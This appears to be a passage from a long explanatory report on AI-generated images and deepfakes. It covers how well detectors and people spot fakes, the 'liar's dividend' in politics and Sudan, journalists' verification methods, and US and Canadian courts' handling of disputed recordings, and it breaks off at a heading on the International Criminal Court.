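Chrysidis and colleagues tested these six systems on about 21,700 images from the social network X. The images came from posts to which volunteers had attached Community Notes, which add corrections or context. Half the images were synthetic, and the other half were miscaptioned pictures, which counted as authentic because a camera had made them.

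GPT-5-mini, a general-purpose model from OpenAI, was the most accurate system, at 69.9%. The best specialised detector, BFree, reached 62.4%. All six systems wrongly flagged authentic pictures as fake, at rates from 15% for GPT-5-mini to 31% for Gemma 3, a Google model that caught more of the fakes.

Chrysidis and colleagues labeled the images in this benchmark using keywords and a vision-language model, which introduced some errors. When they checked a sample by hand, about 91% of the labels on synthetic images and 92% of those on miscaptioned ones were correct. Even a perfect detector would therefore have scored only a little over 90%, and the true accuracy of the best system may be closer to 74%. But the benchmark probably makes the software look better than it is in another way, because its synthetic images are ones that somebody had recognized as fake, and the most convincing fakes may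 be missing.

Performance also became much worse over time. In early 2023, the specialised detector RINE correctly flagged 74.7% of the synthetic images, but by late 2025 this true positive rate had fallen to 39.3%. BFree's fell from 70.7% to 41.7% and Gemma 3's from 82.2% to 62.2%. False positive rates, the share of real photographs wrongly flagged as synthetic, stayed roughly stable. Chrysidis and colleagues attribute the decline to better generators, whose pictures no longer contain the cues that older detectors relied on.

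The table compares, across several of these tests, how strongly a judgment that an item was synthetic indicated that it really was. The tests used different items, so a higher ratio does not necessarily mean greater skill.

| Who or what judged | Synthetic items flagged | Authentic items flagged | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| People, imitation news feed | 39% | 35% | 1.1 |
| People, portraits | 52% | 44% | 1.2 |
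| RINE, images from X in late 2025 | 39% | 31% | 1.3 |
| Reddit community, mixed media | 80% | 33% | 2.4 |
| People, crisis videos | 60% | 23% | 2.6 |
| GPT-5-mini, images from X | 55% | 15% | 3.7 |
| People shown examples of errors | 74% | 20% | 3.7 |
| People without training, same images | 61% | 16% | 3.8 |

None of these accusations is strong evidence, though they are useful. In the earlier example of the mayor who may have taken a bribe, if 45 of every 95 such pictures are fake, a viewer is 53% sure of the mayor's guilt before using the software. The viewer should be 23% sure if GPT-5-mini flags the picture and 68% sure if it does not. These figures hold only if the software does as well on a carefully made political forgery as on the average synthetic image from X.

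When a platform runs such software on everything its users post, most of the images it flags can be authentic. If 1% of a million images are synthetic, GPT-5-mini would correctly flag 5,500 of the 10,000 synthetic ones and wrongly flag about 149,000 authentic ones. Wrong flags also distort researchers' counts of synthetic images, but researchers can correct a total for known error rates, while the platform has to decide about each picture.

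### Software and crisis videos

Detectors did even worse on the crisis videos. Liang and colleagues measured how often seven specialised detectors gave a generated clip a higher suspicion score than a real one, which guessing would achieve 50% of the time. The detectors had managed between 68% and 99% in earlier published tests, but on the crisis clips they averaged between 44% and 57%, depending on the generator. When set to flag only 5% of real clips, they caught on average between 2.8% and 7.5% of the fakes, compared with the 5% that random flagging would have caught.

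Among general-purpose models used without special training, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro did best, with a balanced accuracy (the average of its success rates on real and generated clips) of about 63%. Its score fell to 54% on clips from the hardest generator. Newer or larger models are not necessarily better. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 classified almost every clip as real and caught fewer than 5% of the fakes, but its overall accuracy would still be high in a feed where nearly everything is real.

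Liang and colleagues also found that a detector can score well partly by using clues outside the pictures. One model trained specifically for this task had a balanced accuracy of about 69% when its instructions included the time of each frame. When the researchers replaced the times with frame numbers and left the pictures unchanged, its accuracy fell to about 55%. In its training data, the length of a clip had been a clue to whether it was synthetic, and the model seems to have learned to use that clue. A high score on one collection of videos may therefore be a poor guide to performance on another.

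Sharing a video also makes detection harder, because platforms compress and resize what people post. In a simulation of such sharing, the models trained for detection went from catching nearly half of the fakes to almost none. Most videos that journalists have to check have already gone through this kind of processing.

### Checking the context

Journalists can avoid much of this problem by looking for evidence outside the picture, such as where a building stands or what other people filmed that day. Better generators make faces and shadows more realistic, but they do not change this outside evidence.

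Journalists often start by searching for earlier copies of a picture. If a picture said to show today's flood appeared online six years ago, the caption is false and they don't need to examine the pixels. They also compare buildings, road markings and hills in the picture with maps, satellite images and street-level photographs to locate the scene.

Shadows can help journalists work out when a picture was taken. A two-metre post that casts a two-metre shadow implies that the sun was 45 degrees above the horizon. If journalists also know the location and the direction of the shadow, they can work out the time of day and narrow down the date, usually to two possible periods in the year. They can then compare the picture with weather records. A clip that supposedly shows an attack at noon is suspect if the shadows indicate four o'clock, or if the streets are dry on a day of heavy rain.

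Other footage of the same event is often the best evidence. Two people who filmed an explosion from different streets should have recorded the same smoke, vehicles and sequence of sounds. Journalists also try to reach whoever made the recording and ask for the original file and anything filmed just before or after. They check whether that person could have been there and whether the account that posted the recording has posted false material before.

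Searching for an earlier copy of an image may take a minute, but locating an unfamiliar street can take hours, and reconstructing a disputed event from many recordings can take weeks. On X, many people will have seen a popular picture before volunteers add a Community Note to it. Chrysidis and colleagues found that, among images that eventually received a note, the median time to the first one was 11.7 hours for AI-generated images and 9.4 hours for miscaptioned ones.

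Journalists can disagree about what happened even when a recording is genuine. Abu-Fadel (2026) reports in *When seeing is no longer believing* that news organizations examined the same bystander footage of an explosion at the Al-Ahli Arab Hospital complex in Gaza City in October 2023 and reached conflicting conclusions. The Associated Press amended its investigation when new videos came out but kept its broader assessment. The New York Times later acknowledged problems with its early coverage.

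Investigators can't check an image or video against other footage when none exists. Alison Killing, who works on visual investigations at the Financial Times, told the Columbia Journalism Review that far less footage has come out of Gaza and Iran than came out of Syria and Ukraine. Satellite images have also become scarcer since Planet Labs stopped releasing daily pictures of the Middle East in April 2026. Manisha Ganguly of the Guardian said that investigators once needed little more than a laptop and a phone but may now need expensive software.

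Small alterations are particularly difficult to detect. The verification specialist Henk van Ess describes pictures that are authentic except for one detail, such as the badge on a soldier's uniform. The street, the shadows and the weather would all be correct because a camera recorded them. Van Ess thinks that people who rely only on traditional detective work or only on a detector will probably fail. An unaltered copy of the photograph, or another picture of the same soldier, could expose the change, but journalists may have neither.

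Videos of private events are hard to authenticate because they often contain little that can be checked independently. If an anonymous account posts a clip of a mayor taking an envelope in a windowless office, journalists have no shadows from the sun to measure and no bystanders to call. They could compare the furniture with other pictures of her office and ask where she was that day. But if the furniture matches and she was at work, they have established only that the meeting could have happened.

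## How genuine recordings come to be doubted

A clip from a windowless office is also a problem when it is genuine. If journalists can establish only that the mayor could have taken the envelope, she can say the clip is an AI fake, and nobody can prove her wrong. The law professors Chesney and Citron (2019) call this advantage the *liar's dividend* in *Deep Fakes*.

### How the liar's dividend works

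People first learn, from news reports or public warnings, that software can produce convincing recordings of things that never happened. Later a genuine recording of somebody's misconduct comes out, and the person it shows calls it a deepfake. Some of the audience know that this could be true and withhold belief. The accused person then keeps an office or a reputation they would otherwise have lost.

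Chesney and Citron point out that the liar's dividend grows as the public learns more about deepfakes. They also expect it to help people who want an excuse, such as loyal supporters, who can now reject an unwelcome video without seeming unreasonable. They describe a riskier tactic too, in which the accused makes a deepfake that appears to contradict the accusation. This could backfire badly if someone exposes the deepfake, so it suits people whose accusers lack the means to expose it.

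A denial alone should not be very persuasive, because guilty people deny things too. In the earlier example, a viewer who knew that 45 of every 95 pictures of mayors taking bribes were fake was 53% sure of the mayor's guilt. Suppose every innocent mayor would call such a picture fake, and so would 80% of guilty ones. The mayor's denial should then lower the viewer's belief in her guilt only to 47%. If only 10% of guilty mayors would call the picture fake, her denial should lower that belief to 10%. So falsely calling a picture fake should work best while few guilty people do it, and people who hear such denials after every scandal should learn to ignore them.

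### Testing false denials

In *The Liar's Dividend*, Schiff, Schiff and Bueno (2024) tested whether the tactic works. They ran five survey experiments with 15,287 American adults between February 2021 and November 2022. Participants either watched a video or read its transcript. Each video showed a real story about one of four politicians, two Democrats and two Republicans, who had said something insensitive or embarrassing. None of the four was still in office.

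In most of the experiments, some participants saw no response from the politician, while others read an invented statement in which the politician falsely dismissed the story as misinformation or the video as a deepfake. One version stressed how hard it has become to know what is true, and another blamed political opponents. Participants then said whether they would support the politician, defend them against critics, vote for them or donate to them.

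Two of the experiments, run nearly two years apart, compared text with video. The table shows, in standard deviations, how much each false claim raised support compared with saying nothing.

| What the politician's statement stressed | Text, 2021 | Video, 2021 | Text, 2022 | Video, 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uncertainty about what is true | 0.19 | not significant | 0.24 | not significant |
| Attacks by opponents | 0.15 | not significant | 0.21 | 0.14 |

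A single short denial can have a substantial effect when a scandal is reported in text. In the 2021 experiment, 44% of those who read about the scandal and saw no response said they would not support the politician, compared with between 32% and 34% of those who also read a false denial. Even people from the opposing party became somewhat more favourable.

The same tactic mostly failed against video. This is good evidence that video still had an advantage over text in 2021, since people more readily stopped believing a written report when the politician disputed it. The comparison is not quite fair, however, because a politician disputing a written story only had to say that it was false, while one disputing a video had to say that somebody had gone to the trouble of making a deepfake. Schiff and colleagues acknowledge that this may have made the denial of the video less plausible. Each video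 group in 2021 also had only about 420 people, so the experiment could easily have missed an effect of 0.1 standard deviations.

The 2022 results are less reassuring because blaming opponents now worked against video, and the gap between 0.21 for text and 0.14 for video is small enough to be due to chance. Video therefore seemed to have an advantage against only one of the two tactics. One possible reason is that more people knew about deepfakes. The share who had never heard of them fell from 22% in the first experiment to 8% in the second. But the second experiment also took place just after the midterm elections, when partisan feeling was strong, and recruited people through a different company.

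It is less clear that false denials work by changing what people believe. In the first four experiments, false denials had no consistent effect on belief in the scandal compared with silence. The fifth, which used only text, asked more precisely whether the politician had "really said" the offensive words. Of those who saw no response, 44% thought so, compared with 35% or 36% of those who read a denial. Some people may also support a politician who fights back, whatever they think happened.

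Modern worries about misinformation may also contribute little to the dividend. In another of the text experiments, Schiff and colleagues compared a claim of misinformation with an ordinary denial that did not mention fake news. The claim of misinformation raised support by 0.06 standard deviations more, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Politicians have always been able to deny written reports, and the experiment does not show that they now gain more by doing so. The 2022 result matters because plausible denial is a newer option for video.

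If viewers refuse to believe any denial of a video, innocent people suffer too, such as a politician who truthfully says that a video of her is a deepfake. Schiff and colleagues suggest that she may get no "truth-teller's dividend" either. Their experiments used only real scandals, so they cannot show whether true denials work better than false ones.

### Newer evidence on video

A more recent experiment found a large effect with video, but it made a different comparison. In early 2024, Grohmann, Halle and Appel showed 182 people in Germany, most of them students, a genuine clip in which one of two American state politicians slurred their words (*Deepfake! A Liar's Dividend for Audiovisual Material*, 2026). The participants imagined coming across the clip on social media with a claim that the politician was drunk, then read an invented statement in which the politician either apologized or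 called the video a deepfake.

People who read the deepfake claim rated the politician's leadership ability at 4.4 for one clip and 4.1 for the other, on a scale from 1 to 7. After an apology, both ratings were about 3.0. The deepfake claim also made people more inclined to think someone had manipulated the video.

This is consistent with the finding that false denials of video often failed in 2021 and 2022. Schiff and colleagues compared denial with silence, whereas Grohmann and colleagues compared it with an apology, which admits the charge. A politician who confesses to being drunk at work will look worse than one who does not. Grohmann and colleagues estimate that denial raised leadership ratings by 1.22 points in total, of which only 0.20 came from people doubting the video. The other five-sixths may simply reflect how much confessing lowers a politician's ratings.

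The ratings of the videos themselves are more worrying. Participants rated each clip from 1 (not manipulated) to 7 (manipulated), with 4 meaning undecided. People who had read the politician's apology gave one of the two clips an average of 4.1, so on average they were undecided about a genuine video even though the politician had just admitted that it was true. Slurred speech may be a special case, because forgers could produce it long before AI by slowing a recording down. Even so, these participants do not seem to accept video by default.

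We can no longer safely assume that viewers will reject a false denial of what a video shows, but we do not know how much of video's advantage over text has gone. The clearest evidence for that advantage dates from early 2021, when more than a fifth of participants had not heard of deepfakes, so we should not assume it describes viewers in late 2026.

### Real and alleged deepfakes in Sudan

Unlike people in a civil war, laboratory participants usually have no stake in the scandal. Mohamed (2025), in *Perceived and Actual AI Deepfakes*, studied how Sudanese social media users reacted to one real deepfake and one false allegation of a deepfake, both involving sound recordings. Mohamed classified about 105 of the most-liked comments under each post on X.

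In March 2024, a news presenter posted a recording in which General Abdel Fattah al-Burhan, the head of Sudan's army, seemed to order attacks on civilians. Beam Reports, a Sudanese fact-checking organization, found that AI had generated it. In July 2023, the politician Mubarak Ardol said that AI had produced a leaked recording of him and two others making embarrassing remarks about the 2018 revolution and other political leaders, but investigators found that it was authentic.

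Under the post with the fake recording, 82% of comments expressed distrust and 9% expressed trust. Under Ardol's denial, 91% expressed distrust and 2% expressed trust. He therefore seems to have gained no liar's dividend, at least among the people whose comments others liked.

The reasons people gave suggest that they were not good at telling true recordings from false ones, though this result may make it look as if they were. Only 10% of the reasons for distrusting the first post concerned AI, while far more concerned the presenter's reputation and motives. Some commenters who counted as distrustful accepted the recording and defended what the general seemed to say in it. One argued that the army was right to use the buildings he mentioned because its enemies would otherwise bomb them. Mohamed concludes that people mostly judged the recordings by their own politics, and that a fake that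 suited those politics might well have fooled them.

About 35% of the reasons Ardol's critics gave concerned the recording itself, which they said AI could not have produced. One commenter pointed to overlapping voices and a GPS device speaking in the background. This argument was sensible in 2023, but it will become less reliable as generators learn to imitate such details. A future politician in Ardol's position may then find it easier to persuade critics that a genuine recording is fake.

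The sample is small, and popular comments are a poor guide to public opinion. They may come from organized supporters, and people who were unsure probably had less reason to comment. A survey about another Sudanese case found much more doubt. Early in the war, supporters of the army claimed that Mohamed Hamdan Dagalo (Hemedti), leader of the opposing paramilitary force, was dead and that videos of him were AI-generated. Beam Reports later surveyed 378 people who had heard he was dead and then seen a video of him. Only 53% believed the video was real, and the rest distrusted it or were unsure.

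Mohamed thinks many people wanted the man in the video to be dead, either as a punishment or because his death might end the war. His enemies, rather than the man himself, called the video fake, and part of the public was happy to agree. Mohamed also notes that there were still few deepfakes in Sudanese feeds, so people started using AI as a reason to reject what they disliked without having seen many.

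### Denials by governments and their opponents

Videos meant to prove that a leader is alive and well seem to attract doubt. Schiff and colleagues mention that in Gabon, a claim that a video of the president looking healthy was a deepfake helped set off a failed military coup. In March 2026 The New York Times reported that Benjamin Netanyahu, Israel's prime minister, had posted a "proof of life" video as AI raised doubts, according to a headline listed in the encyclopedia article *Liar's dividend*. Such a video's only purpose is to serve as evidence, so posting another does not help much if people think AI could have made it. A public appearance before independent witnesses would be more convincing.

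People sometimes deny genuine recordings casually, even when little is at stake. In September 2025 President Donald Trump said that a video of someone throwing a bag from an upstairs window of the White House was probably AI-generated, although his press office had already treated it as genuine and told reporters that a contractor was doing maintenance. Trump added that if something really bad happened, he might just have to blame AI, publicly describing the liar's dividend as an option open to him. Defendants have made the same claim about recordings in court, where judges can demand more than an assertion.

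Governments also give people good reason for doubt by publishing fake or altered images and video. In January 2026 the White House posted a picture of the arrest of Nekima Levy Armstrong, a civil rights lawyer in Minnesota, with her face altered so that she appeared to be crying. The homeland security secretary had already posted a version in which she looked composed, so anyone could compare the two. In Sudan, according to Mohamed, the ruling Sovereign Council's official accounts circulated an AI-generated video of the Jebel Marra mountains, and national television broadcast a fake recording of Hemedti whose maker had openly said it was AI-generated.

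These episodes weaken one of the main protections against forgery, judging a picture by its source. Viewers who have seen an official account post an altered photograph should trust the next one from that account less, even if it is genuine. Officials who post altered photographs also make it easier for their opponents to dismiss real evidence that the officials publish later.

### Doubt without a denial

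People can doubt genuine recordings even when nobody with something to hide encourages them to. In 2021, Trump posted a video conceding the 2020 election, and some of his supporters suggested that it was a deepfake. The same year, police in Pennsylvania accused a woman of making a deepfake of high school cheerleaders vaping. Forensic experts found no sign of manipulation in the video, and the officer who arrested her said he had relied on his "naked eye".

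*The Negative Consequences of Informing Voters about Deepfakes* (Ternovski, Kalla and Aronow, 2022) mentions both cases and reports two experiments on whether warnings cause this kind of doubt. In the first, 1,396 Americans watched an actor playing a politician who promised to make doctors try essential oils on cancer patients before conventional medicine. Half saw the real recording, and half saw a deepfake version. Half of each group also read a warning above the video that computers could now make people appear to say things they had never said.

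Among people who watched the deepfake, the warning raised the share who thought it was fake from 24% to 35%. The warning also made people more likely to call the real recording fake. Participants could not tell the two versions apart, whether or not they had read the warning.

The second experiment used only a real video, from a 2002 debate in which Mitt Romney, a Republican then running for governor of Massachusetts, promised to protect a woman's right to choose an abortion. All 1,925 participants knew he was a Republican, so the promise was surprising. Those who had read the warning about deepfakes were again more likely to think the video was fake. The warning was true, but it also affected which policies they associated with Romney afterwards, so some of them ended up knowing less about him.

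The experiments may exaggerate the effect of warnings in ordinary life. A reasonable viewer will take a warning placed directly above a video as a strong hint that something is wrong with it. Someone who reads an article about deepfakes may have forgotten it by the time she watches a speech a few days later. But she may read dozens of such articles in a year, and these experiments measured the effect of one warning.

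Deepfakes themselves can also create uncertainty. A British experiment from 2020, which Ternovski and colleagues cite, used a well-known fake video in which Barack Obama appears to call Donald Trump an insulting name. The 2,005 participants saw either a short clip or the full video, which reveals how a comedian made it. Researchers then asked them whether Obama had ever called Trump that name. About 16% said yes, with little difference between the groups. But 35% to 37% of those who saw a short clip said they didn't know, compared with 28% of those who saw the full video.

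People who were uncertain also reported less trust in news on social media, but the estimated effect of this uncertainty on average trust was only about 0.015 points on a four-point scale. "I don't know" was also a reasonable answer, since nobody can know everything Obama has said in private. The experiment shows that a deepfake can leave people unsure about the event it depicts, but it is weak evidence that one deepfake makes them distrust anything else.

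Experiments on false denials had similar results. Neither Schiff and colleagues nor Grohmann and colleagues found that a false claim of misinformation reduced general trust in the media compared with silence or, for video, with an apology. Trust was already low, at 23% to 33% in the American groups that saw no response, so it had little room to fall. The experiments also tested only a single exposure, so they can't show the effect of years of such claims.

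Political loyalty affects which genuine recordings people doubt. When Barari and colleagues asked people to sort authentic political videos from deepfakes, participants often mistook an authentic video for a deepfake if it showed a politician from their own party in a scandal. Doubting only unwelcome videos, unlike doubting all videos equally, leads people to hold their own party to a lower standard.

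### Rational distrust or healthy caution

In *The Generative AI Paradox*, Ferrara (2026) argues that as synthetic material becomes common and hard to recognize, societies may rationally come to discount digital evidence altogether. Newsrooms, courts and businesses would then have to spend more to establish what happened, a cost he calls an "epistemic tax". People without lawyers or verified accounts would suffer most, because they would have only the recording itself to support their claims.

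Ferrara's argument is conceptual and includes no new data. It predicts that people will rely more on authenticated channels for important information, corrections will take longer to settle disputes, institutions will spend more on verification, and false denials will become more common after major events. Greater reliance on authenticated channels would also follow if people were just becoming more sensible, so it cannot show that Ferrara is right.

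Discounting all digital evidence would not be rational, because even a picture with a likelihood ratio of 2 gives a viewer some information, and many pictures give much more. The argument for discounting it is stronger once the time needed for checking is included. A viewer is right to ignore a clip if it would take her two hours to find out whether it is genuine and she could do little with the answer. But if everyone does this, a genuine recording of a crime changes nothing, and witnesses have less reason to film the next crime.

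The opposing view is that more caution is a healthy correction. Cheng's comparison with banknotes and letterheads suggests that people should trust pictures less once they are easy to forge, and that people have made such adjustments before. Some of the trust is certainly misplaced, since people often mistake synthetic items for authentic ones. Ferrara himself recommends "calibrated skepticism" where the stakes are high.

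Under both views, people will believe fewer pictures. To tell the views apart, researchers have to measure belief in true and false pictures separately. If people are showing healthy caution, their belief in false pictures should fall much more than their belief in true ones. If they are giving up on pictures as evidence, belief in both should fall.

Suppose a viewer believes 80% of genuine clips and 60% of fakes. Blanket doubt might lower both figures by 20 percentage points, to 60% and 40%. Discerning caution might lower them to 75% and 30%. The table shows the effect of each change in an ordinary feed, with ten fakes in 1,000 clips, and among the 95 pictures of mayors taking bribes, of which 45 were fake.

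| Change in the viewer | Ordinary feed | Pictures of mayors taking bribes |
|---|---|---|
| Blanket doubt | Believes 198 fewer genuine clips and 2 fewer fakes | Believes 10 fewer genuine pictures and 9 fewer fakes |
| Discerning caution | Believes about 50 fewer genuine clips and 3 fewer fakes | Believes 2 or 3 fewer genuine pictures and 13 or 14 fewer fakes |

In the ordinary feed, even the discerning viewer loses about 16 true beliefs through caution for every false one she avoids. Her caution could still be worthwhile if the fakes are harmful enough, but she would do better to reserve it for pictures that somebody would gain by faking. So a fall in general trust is not a good sign, even if people have become better at recognizing fakes.

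The effect of the warnings that Ternovski and colleagues tested looks more like blanket doubt, since they made people more suspicious of both real and fake videos without helping them tell the two apart. The Reddit community that became more likely to mistake real items for AI over a year may be another example. But people can get better at spotting fakes without becoming more doubtful of real images. In *Bridging the Gap Between Ideal and Real-world Evaluation* (2025), a study of AI-image detection, people who learned from a few examples went from recognizing 42% of AI-generated images to 56%, while their accuracy on real images rose from 78% to 82%.

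## How courts decide whether a recording is genuine

A court that receives a doubtful recording has to decide what to do with it under written rules. These rules distinguish between whether jurors may see the recording and how far they should believe it.

In a US federal court, the party offering a recording must first *authenticate* it. Rule 901 of the Federal Rules of Evidence requires enough evidence for a reasonable juror to find that the recording is what that party says it is. The evidence can be testimony from someone who knows what the recording shows, proof that the process that produced it was reliable, or distinctive details in the picture. The opponent can challenge the recording by cross-examining witnesses or calling an expert. If the judge admits it, the jury decides whether it is genuine and how much it proves.

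The standard for admission is low. A judge who thinks a clip has a 30% chance of being genuine should still admit it if a reasonable juror could put the chance above 50%.

### Proposals for a stricter test

Several legal scholars think this standard is too low now that anyone can make a convincing fake. According to Cheng, the most prominent proposal comes from Maura Grossman and Paul Grimm. Judges can already exclude evidence if the danger of unfair prejudice substantially outweighs its value as proof. Under Grossman and Grimm's proposal, judges would admit electronic evidence that may be fake only if its value as proof outweighed that danger.

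This test is difficult to apply to a clip like the one of the mayor taking an envelope. The clip would prove a lot if it were genuine and would be very unfair to her if it were fake. A judge can't weigh its value as evidence against that unfairness without first estimating the chance that it is genuine, which is what the parties dispute.

In Law360's *Courts' 'Wait And See' On Deepfake Rule Gets Mixed Reviews*, Rebecca Delfino argues that a judge should have to find a recording more likely than not authentic before the jury sees it, because studies are beginning to show that jurors can't really detect deepfakes.

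Judges may be no better than jurors at spotting fakes by eye, but they can hear experts and examine the original file before any juror sees the clip. This matters because a fake confession may keep influencing jurors after an expert exposes it, much as deepfakes influenced people in Clark and Lewandowsky's experiments despite a warning.

John LaMonaca would require other evidence to corroborate a recording. This would exclude many fakes that have no such support, but it could also exclude genuine recordings of events that left no other trace. A bystander's video of an assault, for example, is often most valuable when no other evidence contradicts the attacker's account.

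### The case for keeping the existing rules

Riana Pfefferkorn, another legal scholar, expects the procedures that courts developed for earlier kinds of manipulated evidence to work for deepfakes too. Cheng agrees, citing pictorial testimony, the old theory that a photograph only illustrates what a witness swears to. He thinks the theory was wrong while photographs were hard to fake, because the photograph was what made jurors believe the witness. In his view, the theory will become right if fakes become free and undetectable, and courts already have ways of testing the witness who presents a recording.

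Diamantis, Sullivan and Alshanetsky (2026) reach a similar conclusion in *Deepest Fakes* by considering the worst case, a deepfake that matches a genuine recording in every respect. Many proposals rely on experts finding flaws in deepfakes, which would not help in this case. They argue that courts can treat such recordings like oral testimony, which has always been easy to falsify. Each side would give the jury information about where the recording came from and who had a reason to fake it, and jurors would become better judges of recordings over time.

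Henry Zhuhao Wang, Gino Cerrone and Justin Sevier question this confidence. They write in their abstract, in Legal Theory Blog's *Wang, Cerrone & Sevier on the Authentication Illusion* (2026), that the federal rules take for granted that judges and jurors can tell genuine from synthetic media well enough for the process to work. The tests in which people did little better than chance support this objection, but those people had only the picture and a few seconds, while jurors may have days and hear from both sides. The objection is strongest when there is little context to examine, as with a clip from a windowless office.

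Cheng replies that courts have generally managed without special rules for eyewitness identification, which jurors also overrate. But he acknowledges an exception in a footnote. In *State v. Henderson* (2011), New Jersey's highest court decided that cross-examination was not enough, and required jury instructions on the reliability of eyewitnesses and a hearing at which the judge screens their evidence.

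### Recordings that nobody can vouch for

Cheng's reason is strongest when someone who was present can say the recording is accurate. No such witness testified in *State v. Amyda*, an Iowa case that Brown (2026) describes in *Claiming deepfake was not enough to get video evidence suppressed*. A woman received a video of someone sexually abusing her while she was asleep. She recognized her bedroom, her clothes, her body and a distinctive tattoo on the defendant's hand. Police never found the device that made the video.

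The defendant argued that AI might have fabricated the video. He also said the prosecution needed a witness who had seen the abuse or could explain how the recording was made. The trial judge disagreed and admitted the video, a jury convicted the defendant, and the Iowa Supreme Court upheld the conviction.

The case supports Cheng's conclusion that existing rules are adequate, but not his reason for it. The woman could not vouch for the event, so she confirmed details in the picture. A deepfake could include those details, since a generator can copy a particular room or hand from reference photographs. But only someone with suitable pictures of both her bedroom and his tattoo could have made one, and the defendant offered no evidence that anyone had.

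A witness can sincerely vouch for a recording and be wrong. In a recent case, *Burnley v. Valentin*, the plaintiff offered a recording of a phone call, and the defendant said the voice was a deepfake. The court accepted the recording because a witness familiar with the defendant's voice recognized it (case digest in Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules, May 2026 meeting papers).

Daniel Capra, the law professor who serves as the committee's reporter, objects that deepfakes can fool people who know the speaker. If a good clone would fool this witness, she would recognize the voice whether or not the call ever took place. Her testimony would have a likelihood ratio close to 1, so it would be almost no evidence that the recording is genuine.

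Footage from fixed cameras is easier to authenticate, because under the silent witness theory people can vouch for the system instead of the event. Capra's digest includes a dispute over surveillance footage from the casino company Caesars, in which the plaintiff believed someone had altered the files. Caesars submitted a forensic analyst's report, the judge watched the footage and found no sign of alteration, and the plaintiff had no evidence to the contrary. When someone films a crime on her phone and sends the clip to the police anonymously, there is no analyst to vouch for the clip.

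### The draft federal rules

The Advisory Committee has drafted a rule for disputes about deepfakes but has not proposed adopting it. *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules* (Furman, 2026) sets out the draft, Rule 901(c), which has two steps. A party who claims that generative AI fabricated a recording must first present enough evidence for a reasonable person to find that it did. If that party succeeds, the other side must persuade the judge that the recording is more likely than not authentic.

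The second step applies Delfino's standard only to recordings that someone has given the court a reason to doubt. For these recordings, a witness who recognizes a voice would not ordinarily be enough to show that one is genuine. In the earlier example of mayors taking bribes, a picture with a 53% chance of being genuine would narrowly pass, but the judge should exclude one that GPT-5-mini had flagged, because it would have only a 23% chance.

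The first step may be harder to get right. A mayor who never took the envelope may have no evidence except her own word. If a court accepts her sworn denial as enough to start the inquiry, it must also accept one from a guilty mayor. Otherwise, she needs something like a forensic report, which a poor defendant in an ordinary criminal case may not be able to afford.

In May 2026 the committee decided not to amend Rule 901 for now, because courts had seen few deepfakes so far. It is keeping the draft amendment ready because changing a federal rule takes a long time. Delfino told Law360 that the committee's caution would leave judges without new tools for at least three to five years.

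A second draft, Rule 707, deals with evidence that is openly AI-generated, such as a program's estimate of how similar two artworks are. Such evidence would have to meet the standards for expert testimony even if no expert presented it. The rule would presumably cover a deepfake detector's score. The party relying on the score would ordinarily need an expert to explain the software, and the judge would consider whether anyone had validated it in similar circumstances. Few detectors would do well on validation, because they lose so much accuracy on newer fakes and compressed video.

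The Advisory Committee published a first version of Rule 707 in August 2025 and received more than 70 written comments. Most commenters thought the term "machine-generated" evidence was too broad. The committee rewrote the rule but did not put it forward, and in June 2026 the Standing Committee, which supervises its work, sent it back for further study, according to Proskauer's *Machine Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules*. The Advisory Committee then scheduled a symposium for October to consider whether courts need either rule, according to LCJ's *Suggested Topics and Questions for Consideration by the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules*.

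States write their own rules of evidence and do not have to wait for the federal ones. In January 2025, the Utah Supreme Court Advisory Committee on the Rules of Evidence (2025) listed a Rule 707 and a change to Rule 901 as "in draft".

### How many cases there have been

Courts have documented very few deepfakes. When the Federal Judicial Center, the research agency of the federal courts, surveyed judges, only 15 reported having dealt with the issue. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Warns Courts May Have No Reliable Way to Spot AI Deepfake Evidence* (2026) gives the number surveyed as 931, which makes the share about 1.6%. Capra's digest describes at least six cases in which someone alleged or submitted a deepfake. A court found that a party had submitted a deepfake in only one of those six.

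In *Mendones v. Cushman and Wakefield*, a 2025 California case, the plaintiffs submitted two videos that supposedly showed a person named Geri Haas speaking. The judge compared them with another video and found the speaker in the two exhibits monotone and robotic, with mouth movements that did not match the words. The plaintiffs had also submitted a doorbell-camera picture that showed a man in colour against a black-and-white background. The judge dismissed the entire case as a punishment.

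The judge caught this fake, but Capra calls it "one of the worst deepfakes ever", and a plaintiff using a late-2026 generator would probably not make the same mistakes. The judge was also suspicious of other exhibits, but wrote that the court lacked the time, funding and technical expertise to examine them.

Judges can report only the fakes that somebody notices or alleges. *Proof Is Becoming a Subscription* (Brinsa, 2026) describes a survey response about a confidential informant who gave the US government fabricated recordings that were convincing enough to get a person in Texas indicted. Prosecutors later dropped the case without explanation, and the truth came out in open court only when a judge sentenced the informant for obstruction of justice. Nobody has established that AI made those recordings, but this episode is a good reason not to treat 15 as an estimate of how many judges have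 seen a fake.

The true number of fake recordings submitted to courts could be fairly low. Parties to a lawsuit can be identified, and a judge can dismiss their case or refer them for prosecution, so the threat of punishment should deter them much more than it deters people who post anonymously online.

Much of the digest concerns unsupported claims that a genuine recording is fake, which courts handle inconsistently. Iowa's appeals court rejected Amyda's claim as "bare conjecture" but treated the possibility of a deepfake as something for jurors to weigh, and his lawyer had argued it at trial. In *United States v. Martinez*, a federal judge refused to let a defendant inspect the government's wiretap equipment for signs of fabrication but left him free to argue the point to the jury. Capra thinks this was a mistake, since one purpose of a deepfake rule is to keep bare allegations away from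 jurors. He notes that New York's highest court has taken a different approach from Iowa's.

Judges can already stop lawyers from encouraging general distrust of recordings, although politicians' press offices face no such restriction. Furman's report cites a 2019 case in which an appeals court upheld a decision to exclude a demonstration of how easy it is to fake text messages, because nothing connected it to the messages in that case. In *Lee v. City of Troy* (2021), a court set aside a judgment after a defence lawyer told jurors, without any basis, that the plaintiff's videos were "manufactured".

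The Canadian Judicial Council advises judges not to accept a claim of fakery just because the technology exists, but also not to dismiss it without consideration (summarized in Lee, 2026, *What the Canadian Judicial Council Says About AI and Deepfake Evidence*). In *R. v. Medow*, an Ontario court accepted that deepfakes are improving but rejected unsupported claims that someone had manipulated police body-camera footage.

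Most people who made unsupported claims in these cases lost, but published decisions are a poor measure of whether such claims work. If a juror doubts a genuine video and the jury acquits, US prosecutors cannot appeal, so there is usually no written opinion.

### Strangers' footage at the International Criminal Court

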